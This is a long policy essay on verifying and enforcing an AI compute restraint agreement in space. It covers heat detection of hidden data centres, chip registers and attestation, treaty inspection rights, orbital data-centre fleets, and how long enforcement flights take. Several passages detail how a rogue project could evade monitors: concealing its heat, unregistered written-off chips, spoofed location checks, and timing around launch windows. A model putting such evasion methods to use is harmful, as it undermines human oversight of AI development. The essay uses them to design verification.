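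An orbiter can detect a data centre's heat because it is close to the ground. NASA's Mars Odyssey, which has circled Mars since 2001, records the ground's heat in squares 100 m across. A data centre's radiators at 300 K would fill more than ten such squares and be 100 degrees warmer than the ground at night. A heat-sensing satellite around each settled world would therefore find any ordinary data centre on the surface, at least if nobody tried to hide it. Cameras would help too. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs the Moon in enough detail to show features half a metre across, so a radiator field the size of fifteen football pitches would be easy to see.

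Satellites already observe data centres on Earth, where heat is harder to detect than on the Moon or Mars. Landsat satellites measure ground temperature in squares 100 m across, and *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) notes that large cities stand out in infrared images from space. But fans and evaporating water carry most of a data centre's heat into the air, so satellites detect warm roofs and cooling equipment instead of the full output. On a sunny afternoon, a warehouse with a dark roof can look just as hot. Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest AI sites from ordinary satellite photographs, partly by measuring the cooling equipment. The Moon has no air to carry heat away, and Mars has very little.

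Away from planets, the watchers' main difficulty is that natural objects are also warm. The main asteroid belt has more than a million asteroids at least 1 km across. A dark one of that size, 2.5 AU from the Sun, absorbs roughly 170 MW of sunlight and re-emits it as heat. A 100 MW site at the same distance would give off about as much heat as an asteroid 760 m across, but it would be hotter. The asteroid would be at about 176 K and glow most strongly near 16 micrometres, while the site's radiators would peak near 10, so a telescope that measured both wavelengths would find an object too hot for its distance from the Sun.

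Farther from the Sun, the site is easier to distinguish from a natural body. At 40 AU the same 1 km asteroid re-emits less than 1 MW, and a natural body would have to be about 12 km across to match the site's total heat. At 44 K such a body gives off almost nothing at 10 micrometres. Any object JWST could see there at that wavelength would be either very large or artificially warm, so a single detection would justify an inspection.

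### How a site could hide its heat

A builder who expects telescopes would hide the heat rather than use a bare radiator at 300 K. The easiest way is to give the panel an insulated, reflective back and turn that side towards Earth. Seen from 40 AU, the whole of Earth's orbit lies within 1.4 degrees of the Sun, so every telescope near Earth sits in about one part in 6,400 of the site's sky. Radiating from one face doubles the panel's area to about 0.2 km², which is a minor drawback. Watchers could counter this by placing telescopes in widely separated parts of the solar system, since a site that has to hide from every direction has nowhere to send its heat.

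Colder radiators need more area, and so more material, but no refrigeration, because heat flows from the warm chips to the colder panel on its own. With 140 km² of panel at 50 K, the site at 40 AU would be invisible to JWST at 10 micrometres. At 100 micrometres it would shine at about 5 microjanskys. The deepest surveys of nearby stars by Herschel, a European far-infrared telescope that stopped observing in 2013, had noise of about 1,200 microjanskys, according to Garrett. No telescope in operation could see the site. PRIMA, a proposed American far-infrared telescope, would improve on Herschel.

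Garrett argues that cold machines are "necessarily vast in area", so running cold shifts their heat to other wavelengths without reducing it. Enforcers could therefore still detect a cold machine, but only with a telescope for those wavelengths.

The mass of the film may be a better protection. At 5 grams per square metre, which Garrett takes from existing solar sails, 140 km² of film would weigh about 700 tonnes, more than the International Space Station, before adding anything to spread the heat across it. The astronomer Jason Wright found, in an analysis Garrett cites, that builders short of mass do best with small, hot structures close to their star. Garrett replies that a civilisation limited by energy over very long times would prefer cold ones. A rogue project racing to finish before anyone notices resembles Wright's case more closely, unless it can manufacture film on site.

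A site could also hide its heat by spreading it over the surface of a natural body. A Kuiper belt object 100 km across re-emits about 6.7 GW of sunlight, and adding 100 MW evenly across its surface would raise its output by 1.5% and its temperature by less than a fifth of a degree. But spreading heat over 31,000 km² of ice would be a large engineering project.

Storing the heat looks much easier. Warming a tonne of ice from 40 K and melting it takes about 630 megajoules, so computers giving off 100 MW would melt about 5 million tonnes in a year, a cube roughly 175 m on a side. A nuclear reactor typically gives off another two watts of heat for every watt of electricity, so over five years the reactor and computers together would melt about 75 million tonnes, a cube some 430 m on a side. Many comets and Kuiper belt objects are far larger than that. Heat takes decades or longer to seep through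 100 m of ice, so none would reach the surface during a five-year project.

Garrett dismisses heat storage for civilisations that capture a star's whole output, because no store is big enough, but a 100 MW site doesn't face that constraint. If a group could get a reactor, chips and drilling equipment to an icy body, it could hide the site's heat in the ice for longer than the project needed. Ice on Mars could also absorb the heat, but it starts out warmer, so the site would need more of it, about 7 million tonnes a year for the computers alone. Mining, landings and shipments would still leave traces, but failing to find heat with a telescope would not prove that nobody is computing.

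### Power without purpose

Heat shows how much power a site uses but not what the power is for. Melting metal, heating greenhouses and making rocket propellant from ice all give off heat, and a growing settlement would do all of them. An aluminium smelter and a data centre that each draw 100 MW need the same radiator area if their radiators are equally hot.

Observers also cannot easily tell from a data centre's heat what it is computing. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay about governing distant colonies, imagines two parties in different galaxies who agree to run certain computations for each other. A computer that keeps the agreement looks much the same from space as one that breaks it. A licensed data centre on the Moon that switched from weather forecasting to forbidden training would show no change, provided its chips were already busy.

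Heat is therefore little help in the weeks and months scenarios, which would probably start at a known data centre. It is most useful in the years scenario, where enforcers are looking for a hidden site. But a survey like WISE takes six months to cover the sky once, which could delay detection by that long.

Heat can also confirm a shutdown. If a regime orders a data centre to stop, its radiators should cool, and an orbiter can detect whether they do. To verify anything subtler than a shutdown, inspectors need to check the chips on site.

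### What searches around other stars have found

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for alien civilisations by their waste heat. He supposed that a civilisation that needed a lot of energy would surround its star with collectors, which would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared. This structure is now called a Dyson sphere, although a swarm of separate satellites would also work. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* explains that the method is appealing because it assumes almost nothing about the aliens beyond the laws of thermodynamics. It works even if they send no messages and do not want to be found, so it is suitable for watching a colony that does not want attention.

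The Ĝ survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) applied the idea to whole galaxies. The part published in 2015 covered about 100,000 galaxies that appeared as more than points in WISE images. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 emitted enough of that heat to be consistent with converting more than 50%. Dust was the main obstacle, because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared.

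The fifth instalment, published in August 2026, accounts for dust by modelling it. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* fitted the light of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 wavelength bands, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared, with models of their stars, dust and central black holes. To test the method, the team added artificial waste heat to the data 1,419 times. In galaxies that no longer form many stars, the method detected swarms that absorbed as little as 4 or 5% of the starlight. In the original data, no galaxy fitted better with a swarm than without one. For the typical quiet galaxy, the upper limit on the share of starlight a swarm could absorb was 0.3%.

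*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers far more galaxies, about 20,000, and reports limits of 2 to 3%. The Ĝ team object that it doesn't measure the share for individual galaxies. It instead divides a typical heat limit by the starlight of a standard Milky Way, and it leaves out the dustiest galaxies, where waste heat would be hardest to recognise.

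Individual stars offer a closer comparison with a human colony. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined optical, near-infrared and WISE measurements of about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and looked for matches to 220,745 models of stars with partial Dyson spheres. About 320,000 stars had usable measurements at both of WISE's longer wavelengths, and about 11,000 of those fitted a model well. After the team removed stars inside dusty clouds, young stars and blurred images, seven candidates remained, all small, cool stars called M dwarfs. The search could only detect partial spheres that captured at least 10% of a star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 700 K.

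Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates and proposed a simpler explanation, that dusty galaxies far behind the stars supplied the infrared light. WISE's images were too blurred to separate a star from a galaxy behind it. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, took spectra of some candidates and found ordinary M dwarfs. The stars showed no sign of being young, which would have explained a dusty disc, so the optical data alone did not explain the extra infrared light.

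Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used JWST to settle two cases, finding a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE blurs together everything within 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and within 12 arcseconds at 22, so it had measured the light of each star and galaxy together. For the candidate labelled D, the galaxy supplied about 98% of the light at 15 micrometres. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) had checked older images of nine candidates and found strong signs of contamination for two and weaker signs for five others. It found no signs for D, missing the galaxy that JWST clearly detected.

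Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why Suazo and colleagues underestimated the problem. The original team applied the odds of a chance alignment only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths, so some of the misleading cases came from the full sample of 5 million. A search of millions of objects for a rogue site would have the same problem, because even rare coincidences happen many times in a sample that large. Each false alarm also takes up time on a telescope like JWST.

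*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that if all seven candidates are false, fewer than about 7 stars in 10 million have a swarm that Hephaistos could detect.

### Watching a colony from another star

These searches would miss any colony that people might plausibly found in the coming centuries. A tenth of Proxima Centauri's light is about 6 × 10^22 W, which is 3 billion times the power humanity uses today, about 2 × 10^13 W. A close look at one nearby star can detect much fainter heat than a survey of millions. Garrett estimates that existing submillimetre instruments could detect about 7 × 10^17 W of cold waste heat around Proxima, which is still 35,000 times humanity's consumption.

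Even without the star's glare, JWST could detect warm radiators at that distance only if they emitted at least about 4.5 × 10^15 W, more than 200 times humanity's energy consumption. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* cites a proposal to map cities on planets around nearby stars by their heat. This would require a telescope about 70 m across, ten times the width of JWST's mirror, and a civilisation using about 50 times as much energy as ours.

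*The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022) reports that JWST's mid-infrared camera is about 50 times as sensitive as its predecessor, the Spitzer Space Telescope. Telescopes will improve further, but detecting the 100 MW site at Proxima would take between four and five more jumps of that size. With the same three-hour exposure, a cold space telescope would need a mirror about 40 km across, or about 11 km if it could observe for a month, and it would have to block out the star almost perfectly. Such an instrument is physically possible, but a small heat sensor sent with the colonists could achieve the same result.

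Until someone builds the giant telescope or sends the sensor, a colony at Proxima could use about 650 GW to run a thousand times the hidden computing in Plan A and still be thousands of times too faint for JWST to detect.

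## Inspecting computers in orbit and on other worlds

An orbiter can detect a site on Mars by its heat, but not what the computers inside are doing. Finding that out requires inspectors or their instruments inside the site. Proposals for checking an AI agreement on Earth combine paperwork, electronics and visits, and some of these lose effectiveness at much shorter distances than others.

### What inspectors can learn on site

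Observers outside a data centre can only estimate its computing capacity from its power. An estimate that assumes H100s could be several times too low, because newer chips do several times as much computing per watt. Inspectors inside can read the chips' serial numbers. Images can still help catch false statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the activity visible at their sites.

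Inspectors can also measure the power each rack of chips uses. During training, thousands of chips compute in step and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips answering users' requests use power less regularly. These patterns can suggest what the chips are doing but can't prove it, because operators already run dummy calculations to smooth out training's power swings for the electricity grid.

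In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check how an AI model was trained. The developer records the code and data and saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, repeat the computation on chips they trust, and see whether they get the same weights. Repeating 1% of the intervals takes about 1% of the original computation. The method can confirm that a declared run went as described, but only a full chip count can rule out a second run on undeclared chips.

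### How the checks cope with delay

Distance delays communication, weakens data links and makes broken equipment hard to replace, as the table shows. A saved copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte. The Moon's figure uses the 622 megabits a second that NASA achieved by laser in 2013. The other figures start from the Psyche probe's rate and assume that rates fall with the square of the distance.

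| Place | Twenty questions, each waiting for the last answer | Sending a terabyte by laser | Sending a new inspector or device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about a minute | 4 hours | about 3 days, if a rocket is ready |
| Mars, at its farthest | 15 hours | 12 days | 6 to 9 months, after a wait of up to 26 months |
| Neptune | 7 days | 4 years | at least 12 years |

A chip register, which lists every advanced chip with its owner and location, would work anywhere in the solar system, since an entry that arrives four hours late is still useful. The register that Scher and colleagues propose relies on AI chips being made by only a few companies. Until settlements make their own chips, every chip used off Earth would also have to pass through a launch site, which would serve as a second checkpoint.

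The register's weak point is that operators could write off chips that still work. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of orbital data centres, assumes that hardware failures remove about 9% of computing capacity a year. At that rate, a Martian data centre with 100,000 chips would write off 9,000 in its first year. If a tenth of those still worked, the operator would have 900 unregistered chips, which could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft in about two weeks. To prevent this, someone would have to watch the written-off chips being destroyed.

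Declared sites would be harder to check on another world than on Earth. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its drawings, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same with data centres to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors could check modules built on Earth before launch, but only someone on Mars could check a tunnel dug there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers that use a lot of power, because a shared building's total power use reveals little about the chips. That looks feasible on Earth within a year or two, but a young settlement would probably have one computer room for everything, including life support.

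Some proposals build location checks into the chip itself. The chip answers a coded query, and its response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. This method fails if the query comes from another world. A chip hidden on Earth could wait 2.6 seconds before answering a query from Earth and appear to be on the Moon. Each world would therefore need several servers near its chips to send the queries.

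Other designs would make a chip stop working unless it receives a fresh licence at regular intervals. A radio signal takes only eight hours to travel to Neptune and back, so the normal signal delay does not matter. But the Sun can block contact with Mars for two to three weeks, and without a relay satellite the licence would have to last at least that long. A site whose licence Earth had refused to renew could then keep computing for three weeks, more than half of the breakout time in the weeks scenario.

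None of this hardware is ready to replace the on-site inspectors in MIRI's draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Rechecking a training run from Earth also becomes impractical once each saved copy takes years to arrive, so inspectors at Neptune would need a trusted computer there and would send home only the result.

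### Who guards the inspectors' equipment

The far end of the link would therefore hold timing servers, cameras, seals and a trusted computer, all within reach of the people they are meant to watch. In December 2002 North Korea broke the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The equipment alerted the agency at once but could not stop North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later.

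An alarm from a monitoring device on Mars would reach Earth within 22 minutes. The device does not need to detect tampering if it sends a signed message every hour, because a missing message would serve as the warning. But messages also stop when a device breaks. If each device lasts twenty years on average, a site with 1,000 of them will lose about one a week. On Earth a technician could replace it, but on Mars the inspectors would need spares and the right to install them, since an operator who did the repairs could install a fake.

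Robots could do some of the inspections on the Moon, where operators on Earth can steer them almost live, as Soviet crews did with the Lunokhod 1 rover in 1970. Mars is too far away for that, so its rovers carry out plans that controllers send in advance.

Resident inspectors on Mars would stay for about two years, because launch windows come about that often. Unless the inspectors had a separate habitat, their hosts would control their air, water and power, and could pressure them without openly threatening them. Inspectors might also come to sympathise with neighbours they depend on. The joint American and Chinese approval in MIRI's draft would help unless both inspectors came to side with the settlement.

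*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also relies on information from staff, and suggests hiding a project across very many small sites would take many accomplices. A settlement of a few hundred people might struggle to keep such a secret. But a whistleblower on Mars would have to live among the people they had reported until the next ship left for Earth.

### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

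The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than a hundred states, including the United States, China and Russia, already contains some of what an AI agreement would need. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to give companies "authorization and continuing supervision". If the United States joined an AI restraint regime, it would therefore be responsible for an American company's satellite that broke the rules. But the article leaves supervision to the company's own government and gives other states no right to check how well that government does it.

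Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the state that registers a space object "jurisdiction and control" over it, wherever it goes. A government could therefore order its own satellites to comply, but boarding another state's satellite without consent would be a violation. Businesses present this as an advantage. According to ERP Today's *AI's Data Center Crunch Sends Compute Ambitions into Orbit*, a data vault on a satellite can stay under one nation's jurisdiction, out of physical reach of adversaries on the ground.

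Companies could also look for a lenient registry, as shipowners do when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia. A state outside the AI agreement could register a data centre and owe the other states nothing under that agreement. Under the Registration Convention of the 1970s, states report an object's orbit and "general function", which would not reveal how many chips are on board.

The only right to visit is in Article XII. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles "on the Moon and other celestial bodies" to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable advance notice. No state has ever used it, because no two states have had people living on another world at the same time. It has several gaps:

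- It does not cover satellites or free-floating stations, so the computers that companies are planning now fall outside it.
- It sets no deadline. A host could prolong the consultations on safety that the article requires before a visit.
- It allows a visit, but does not mention opening equipment, reading logs or taking measurements.
- "Reciprocity" is unclear. On one reading, a state with no station of its own has nothing to offer in return and cannot demand a visit.

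The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is stricter, letting its main parties send observers to any station at any time. They have carried out dozens of inspections. Copying that rule would make a difference on the Moon. On Mars, the inspectors' flight from Earth would give the host months of notice whatever the treaty required, and the host could use that time to move chips or erase files.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the gaps are. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) describes a vacuum, and Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (2025), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds no binding rules that deal explicitly with AI in space. Articles VI and VIII clearly establish who is in charge, so "vacuum" is too strong on that question. The gap is in access for everyone else, which has attracted less attention.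 The chapter on space treaties in the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) examines Articles II, VI and VII, on territorial claims, responsibility and liability, but has no section on the visits in Article XII.

### Data centres in orbit

There is still very little off-world compute, meaning AI chips and data centres in orbit, on the Moon or beyond. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) reports that a computer Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent to the International Space Station in 2021 ran protein-folding models and software for spotting wildfires. The 12 satellites of China's Three-Body Computing Constellation have run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. Its builders say the satellites can together perform 5 × 10^15 operations a second, about as many as two or three H100 chips, and plan some 2,800 satellites. The American startup Starcloud launched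 a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a small language model.

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a much larger plan, authorising SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. Riley (2026) sets out the terms in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*. The satellites will fly between 500 and 1,002 km up. SpaceX must have the first one working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or lose the licence. The FCC accepted its plan for limiting debris only below 600 km, so SpaceX must submit another before using the higher orbits.

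Nvidia announced the computer for these satellites on 1 December (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). The computer, called Kyber Galaxy, links 72 of Nvidia's Rubin AI chips in a third of the space of the version used on Earth, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the first satellite could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027.

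In February 2026 Musk wrote that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW annually. As a rough check, an earlier Nvidia rack with 72 chips draws about 120 kW, so a million satellites with one such rack each would use about 120 GW. For comparison, Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 GW of new data centres on the ground by 2030.

Rivals are planning their own fleets. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has applied to launch up to 51,600 data-centre satellites, and Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* reports that two prototypes carrying Google's AI chips are due to launch by early 2027. In March Nvidia announced a chip module for space, and Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) lists Starcloud, Axiom Space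 and Aetherflux among the companies working with it.

How much of this will be launched is uncertain. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, told the FCC that SpaceX would need "centuries" to finish deploying its satellites, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) questions whether large data centres can be cooled in space. Forethought's detailed study found cooling manageable, with radiators making up 2 to 5% of the total cost.

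Forethought estimates that data centres in orbit would cost the same as those on the ground if launch costs fell from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $100. That fall depends almost entirely on SpaceX making its Starship rocket reusable. Forethought expects little computing in orbit before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but thinks much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. An AI restraint regime lasting decades would have to deal with computers in orbit.

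### Easy to count, hard to board

A satellite is much easier to find than a bunker. Each Starmind satellite will be 70 to 75 m in size, about two-thirds the length of the International Space Station, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). SpaceX says in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to its critics at the FCC, that it shares its satellites' predicted paths about once an hour and publishes them on Space-Track, a US military website. Others can check these paths, and the Aerospace Corporation (2024), a US research organisation, suggests that arms-control agreements for space could use tracking data from private companies as an independent check.

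The chip count should also stay accurate for longer than on the ground, because nobody can add chips to a satellite in low orbit unnoticed. When a satellite burns up in the atmosphere, trackers can confirm it and its chips can come off the register. SpaceX has asked to move some old satellites into disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun instead, but the FCC deferred the request for lack of information. A retired satellite orbiting the Sun could carry working chips out of the reach of an AI agreement's inspectors.

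Tracking a satellite does not reveal what it is doing. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but gives nobody the right to check a satellite for one. It was signed five years after an American nuclear test that damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in space, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). American officials have linked the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553, launched in 2022, to the development of a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia says the satellite is testing how well instruments withstand radiation. Anyone with a radar can track it, but tracking has not settled the dispute.

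Spacecraft can already get close enough to inspect objects in orbit. In 2024 a craft built by the Japanese company Astroscale flew to within about 15 m of an abandoned rocket stage. In SpaceX's illustrative layout, about half the satellites would share 44 orbital planes. Some of those planes would each hold 11,131 satellites flying in single file, about 4 km apart, so an inspection craft could drift from one to the next using little fuel. At one satellite a day, it would need about 30 years to finish a single plane, and it would see only the outside of each satellite.

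There would also be far too many sites. A satellite with 72 Rubin chips would exceed the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, even if each Rubin chip counted as only one H100, although it is several times faster. Every Starmind satellite would therefore need monitoring. A single satellite could train a model on its own, although Forethought expects slow links between satellites to limit them to running finished models, at least at first. Its 72 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over five months at H100 speed, and in weeks at Rubin speed.

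Lack of access is already a practical problem for lawyers who advise satellite customers. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) warns that a standard contractual right to audit a data centre is "effectively unenforceable" in orbit. It recommends registering AI systems with an international body before launch and using remote attestation afterwards. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key built in at the factory to sign a statement of what software it is running, and an inspector anywhere can check the signature.

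On the ground, an owner can attack the key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted such keys using under $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. Once a satellite is in orbit, its owner, like the inspectors, cannot reach its memory. The difficulty of boarding a satellite therefore protects the inspectors' device as well as the operator's secrets, and a sealed satellite may be easier to trust than a data centre on Mars, where the owner has daily access to the hardware. The operator could still attack the device through software or cut its power, though a loss of signal would draw attention.

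Staying in contact with the device need not be a problem. Starmind satellites will send most of their data by laser through other satellites, which should keep them in contact almost continuously, whereas the orbital data centre described in *Glass Box at Orbit* runs on its own for 86 minutes of every orbit.

This depends on inspectors checking each satellite before launch. If satellites last five years, as Forethought assumes, keeping a million in orbit means launching about 550 a day, or 200,000 a year. If 1% of a year's satellites had been tampered with, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 20 had been tampered with, carrying 1,440 chips in total, inspectors would have to open about 28,000 for the same chance.

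SpaceX also owns the AI company xAI, so the same firm could build the satellites, launch them and develop the models they run. Inspectors would easily know whose factory to inspect. But a small team can control a whole constellation, which weakens the argument that spreading a project over thousands of sites requires many accomplices.

Military work would also hinder inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI data centres are much harder to inspect inside military installations, where visitors might learn secrets. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants governments to agree in advance how the laws of war treat civilian data centres in orbit and those that help to aim weapons. It also wants operators to publish how many satellites they have, their orbits and their dependence on ground stations, but an AI agreement would also require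 chip counts. If some Starmind satellites did work for the Pentagon, the United States would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors open any of them.

Satellites' short lifetimes would partly make up for a late start to monitoring. Nobody could fit a monitoring device to the satellites already in orbit, but if governments required one on every new satellite from 2032, nearly the whole fleet would carry one by about 2037, and no inspector would have to leave Earth.

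## Reaching a rogue site in time to stop it

An alarm from a monitoring device helps only if enforcers can act before the project finishes. They could send a shut-off signal to equipment on the site, use forces already nearby, strike the site with a craft that never slows down, or send a ship that brakes and lands. Signals and nearby forces can arrive within hours or days, but the equipment or forces must be in place before the violation. Strikes and landings can start from Earth after the alarm, but they take as long as the flight.

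### What each method can do

A shut-off device might cut a data centre's power or stop renewing the licences its chips need. At worst, it takes 2.6 seconds for news of a violation to reach Earth from the Moon and for the shut-off order to travel back. The same exchange takes 45 minutes for Mars, under two hours for Jupiter and 11 hours for a site 40 AU away in the Kuiper belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. The order has no effect if the operator has already disabled the device or moved the chips to a room the device doesn't control.

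Forces stationed nearby can deal with a rogue operator. A craft in low polar orbit around Mars passes near every site on the planet at least once a day. Among Jupiter's large moons, the flight from Ganymede to Callisto that uses the least fuel takes about six days, after a wait of up to twelve days for the moons to line up. In the Kuiper belt, forces would need to be on or orbiting the same body as the site. If the belt holds about 100,000 bodies more than 100 km across, as some astronomers estimate, neighbours of that size lie more than half an AU apart, and a ship as fast as New Horizons would need two months or more to get from one to the next.

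A flyby strike is the fastest response that can start from Earth. New Horizons passed the Moon's orbit in nine hours and crossed the orbit of Mars after 78 days. A craft moving at New Horizons' later cruising speed of about 14 km/s hits with more than twenty times the energy of its own weight in TNT, so it needs no warhead. The attackers get one attempt and cannot look inside the building first. MIRI's draft obliges them to stop if the project stops, and they can call the strike off late, since a nudge of 1 m/s ten days before arrival moves the craft's path by about 860 km. But the people at the site may see the craft coming, and could spend the weeks before it arrives moving chips or sending a copy of the model elsewhere.

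People or robots who land can enter the building, tell whether it is a data centre or a smelter, and switch off the computers without wrecking the surrounding settlement. Landing is the least destructive way to intervene from Earth but also the slowest, because the ship has to brake before it arrives.

### Why stopping costs as much as going

Nothing in empty space slows a ship down. If its engines have added 10 km/s to get it somewhere quickly, they have to remove about 10 km/s on arrival, so stopping roughly doubles the total change of speed. The fuel needed grows by much more than that. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a ship's mass before burning its fuel, M, to its mass afterwards, m:

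M/m = e^(Δv/u)

Here Δv is the total change of speed and u is the speed of the exhaust, about 3.7 km/s for the methane engines of SpaceX's Starship. Because Δv is in the exponent, doubling it squares the ratio.

Leaving low Earth orbit for Jupiter on the path that uses the least fuel takes about 6.3 km/s. A craft that only flies past must start with 5.4 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. Landing on Callisto takes about another 5.3 km/s, which raises the starting mass to 22 tonnes. Stopping at Pluto takes far more mass, because a craft approaching at 14 km/s would need 43 tonnes on arrival for every tonne it brought to a stop, and it would have to carry all 43 across the solar system.

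Mars is easier to reach quickly because its atmosphere can help slow an arriving ship. *3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship* (Kingdon, 2025) describes 90-day flights for 2033 and 2035. On the 2035 flight, the ship would reach Mars at 9.7 km/s. Its engines would slow it by 2.9 km/s just before arrival, and friction with the thin atmosphere would slow it by another 1.85 km/s, leaving it in an elongated orbit. Landing would need only about 0.5 km/s more from the engines. In Universe Today's *Missions to Mars with the Starship Could Only Take Three Months*, Kingdon explained that Starship could get to Mars in about three months in any launch window, but might hit the atmosphere too fast to survive. That limit does not apply to a strike craft, which doesn't have to land intact.

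### Why Mars windows open every 26 months

Ships to Mars usually follow a path close to the Hohmann transfer, which needs the least energy. This path is half of an ellipse around the Sun that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's orbit at the other. *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*, a school lesson from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates the trip time from Kepler's third law, under which the square of an orbit's period in years equals the cube of its average radius in AU. Mars orbits at 1.52 AU, so the ellipse has an average radius of 1.26 AU and a full circuit takes 1.41 years, or 517 days. The trip covers half the ellipse and takes 259 days. Mars travels 136 degrees around the Sun in that time, so the ship has to leave when Mars is 44 degrees ahead of Earth.

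Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so the planets return to the same arrangement about every 780 days, or 26 months. The Canadian Space Agency's *What are launch windows and how are they determined?* (2026) gives the launch window for Mars as two to three weeks in each cycle. For Artemis, NASA's crewed Moon programme, the window is a few days each month, although a simpler ship built for emergencies could probably leave for the Moon on most days.

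Kepler's law also gives about 2.7 years for the trip to Jupiter that uses the least fuel, and 46 years for one to 40 AU. Launch windows to these places come more often than those to Mars, about every 13 months for Jupiter and every year for the Kuiper belt, because distant bodies move only a little while Earth circles the Sun. A faster launch widens the window. By a rough calculation, a strike craft launched as fast as New Horizons could leave for Mars during about three months of each cycle.

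The leaders of a rogue project can time its start around launch windows. If they start just after a window closes, Earth cannot send a ship by the usual route for more than two years, and that ship then needs another nine months to arrive.

### What faster engines would change

Using more fuel already shortens the trip to Mars. Kingdon's ships leave low Earth orbit with a boost of 4.6 km/s, compared with 3.6 km/s for a 180-day flight in 2033. According to Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*, a trip of three to four months requires filling the ship in orbit with 1,200 tonnes of propellant.

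Kingdon's expedition of six ships needs about 45 launches, which would take two to three months at the rate SpaceX launched Falcon 9 rockets in late 2024. A response force would have to wait in orbit with full tanks, and heat and reflected sunlight from Earth make it hard to keep liquid oxygen cold there for long. Kingdon also finds no 90-day departure between 2035 and 2048 that needs as little energy. Even these trip times are in doubt, because *About feasibility of SpaceX's human exploration Mars mission scenario with Starship* modelled trips that were more than 30 days longer than SpaceX's targets of 80 to 140 days in every launch opportunity.

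Nuclear power will not shorten the journey much any time soon. NASA plans to launch SR-1 Freedom, the first interplanetary spacecraft powered by a nuclear reactor, towards Mars by the end of 2028, and announced in November that it had completed a major review of the design (NASA, 2026). The reactor will generate electricity to charge the particles of a gas and push them out, which produces thrust. *MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028* (2026) gives its power as at least 20 kW and quotes an Energy Department official who calls the method "very low thrust, but very efficient". With 20 kW and a typical exhaust speed of 20 km/s, the thrust is about one newton, the weight of a small apple. That would speed up a ten-tonne craft by about 9 m/s a day. The efficiency allows a ship to carry more cargo for the same fuel, but SR-1 is due to arrive in 2029,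 not much faster than an ordinary flight.

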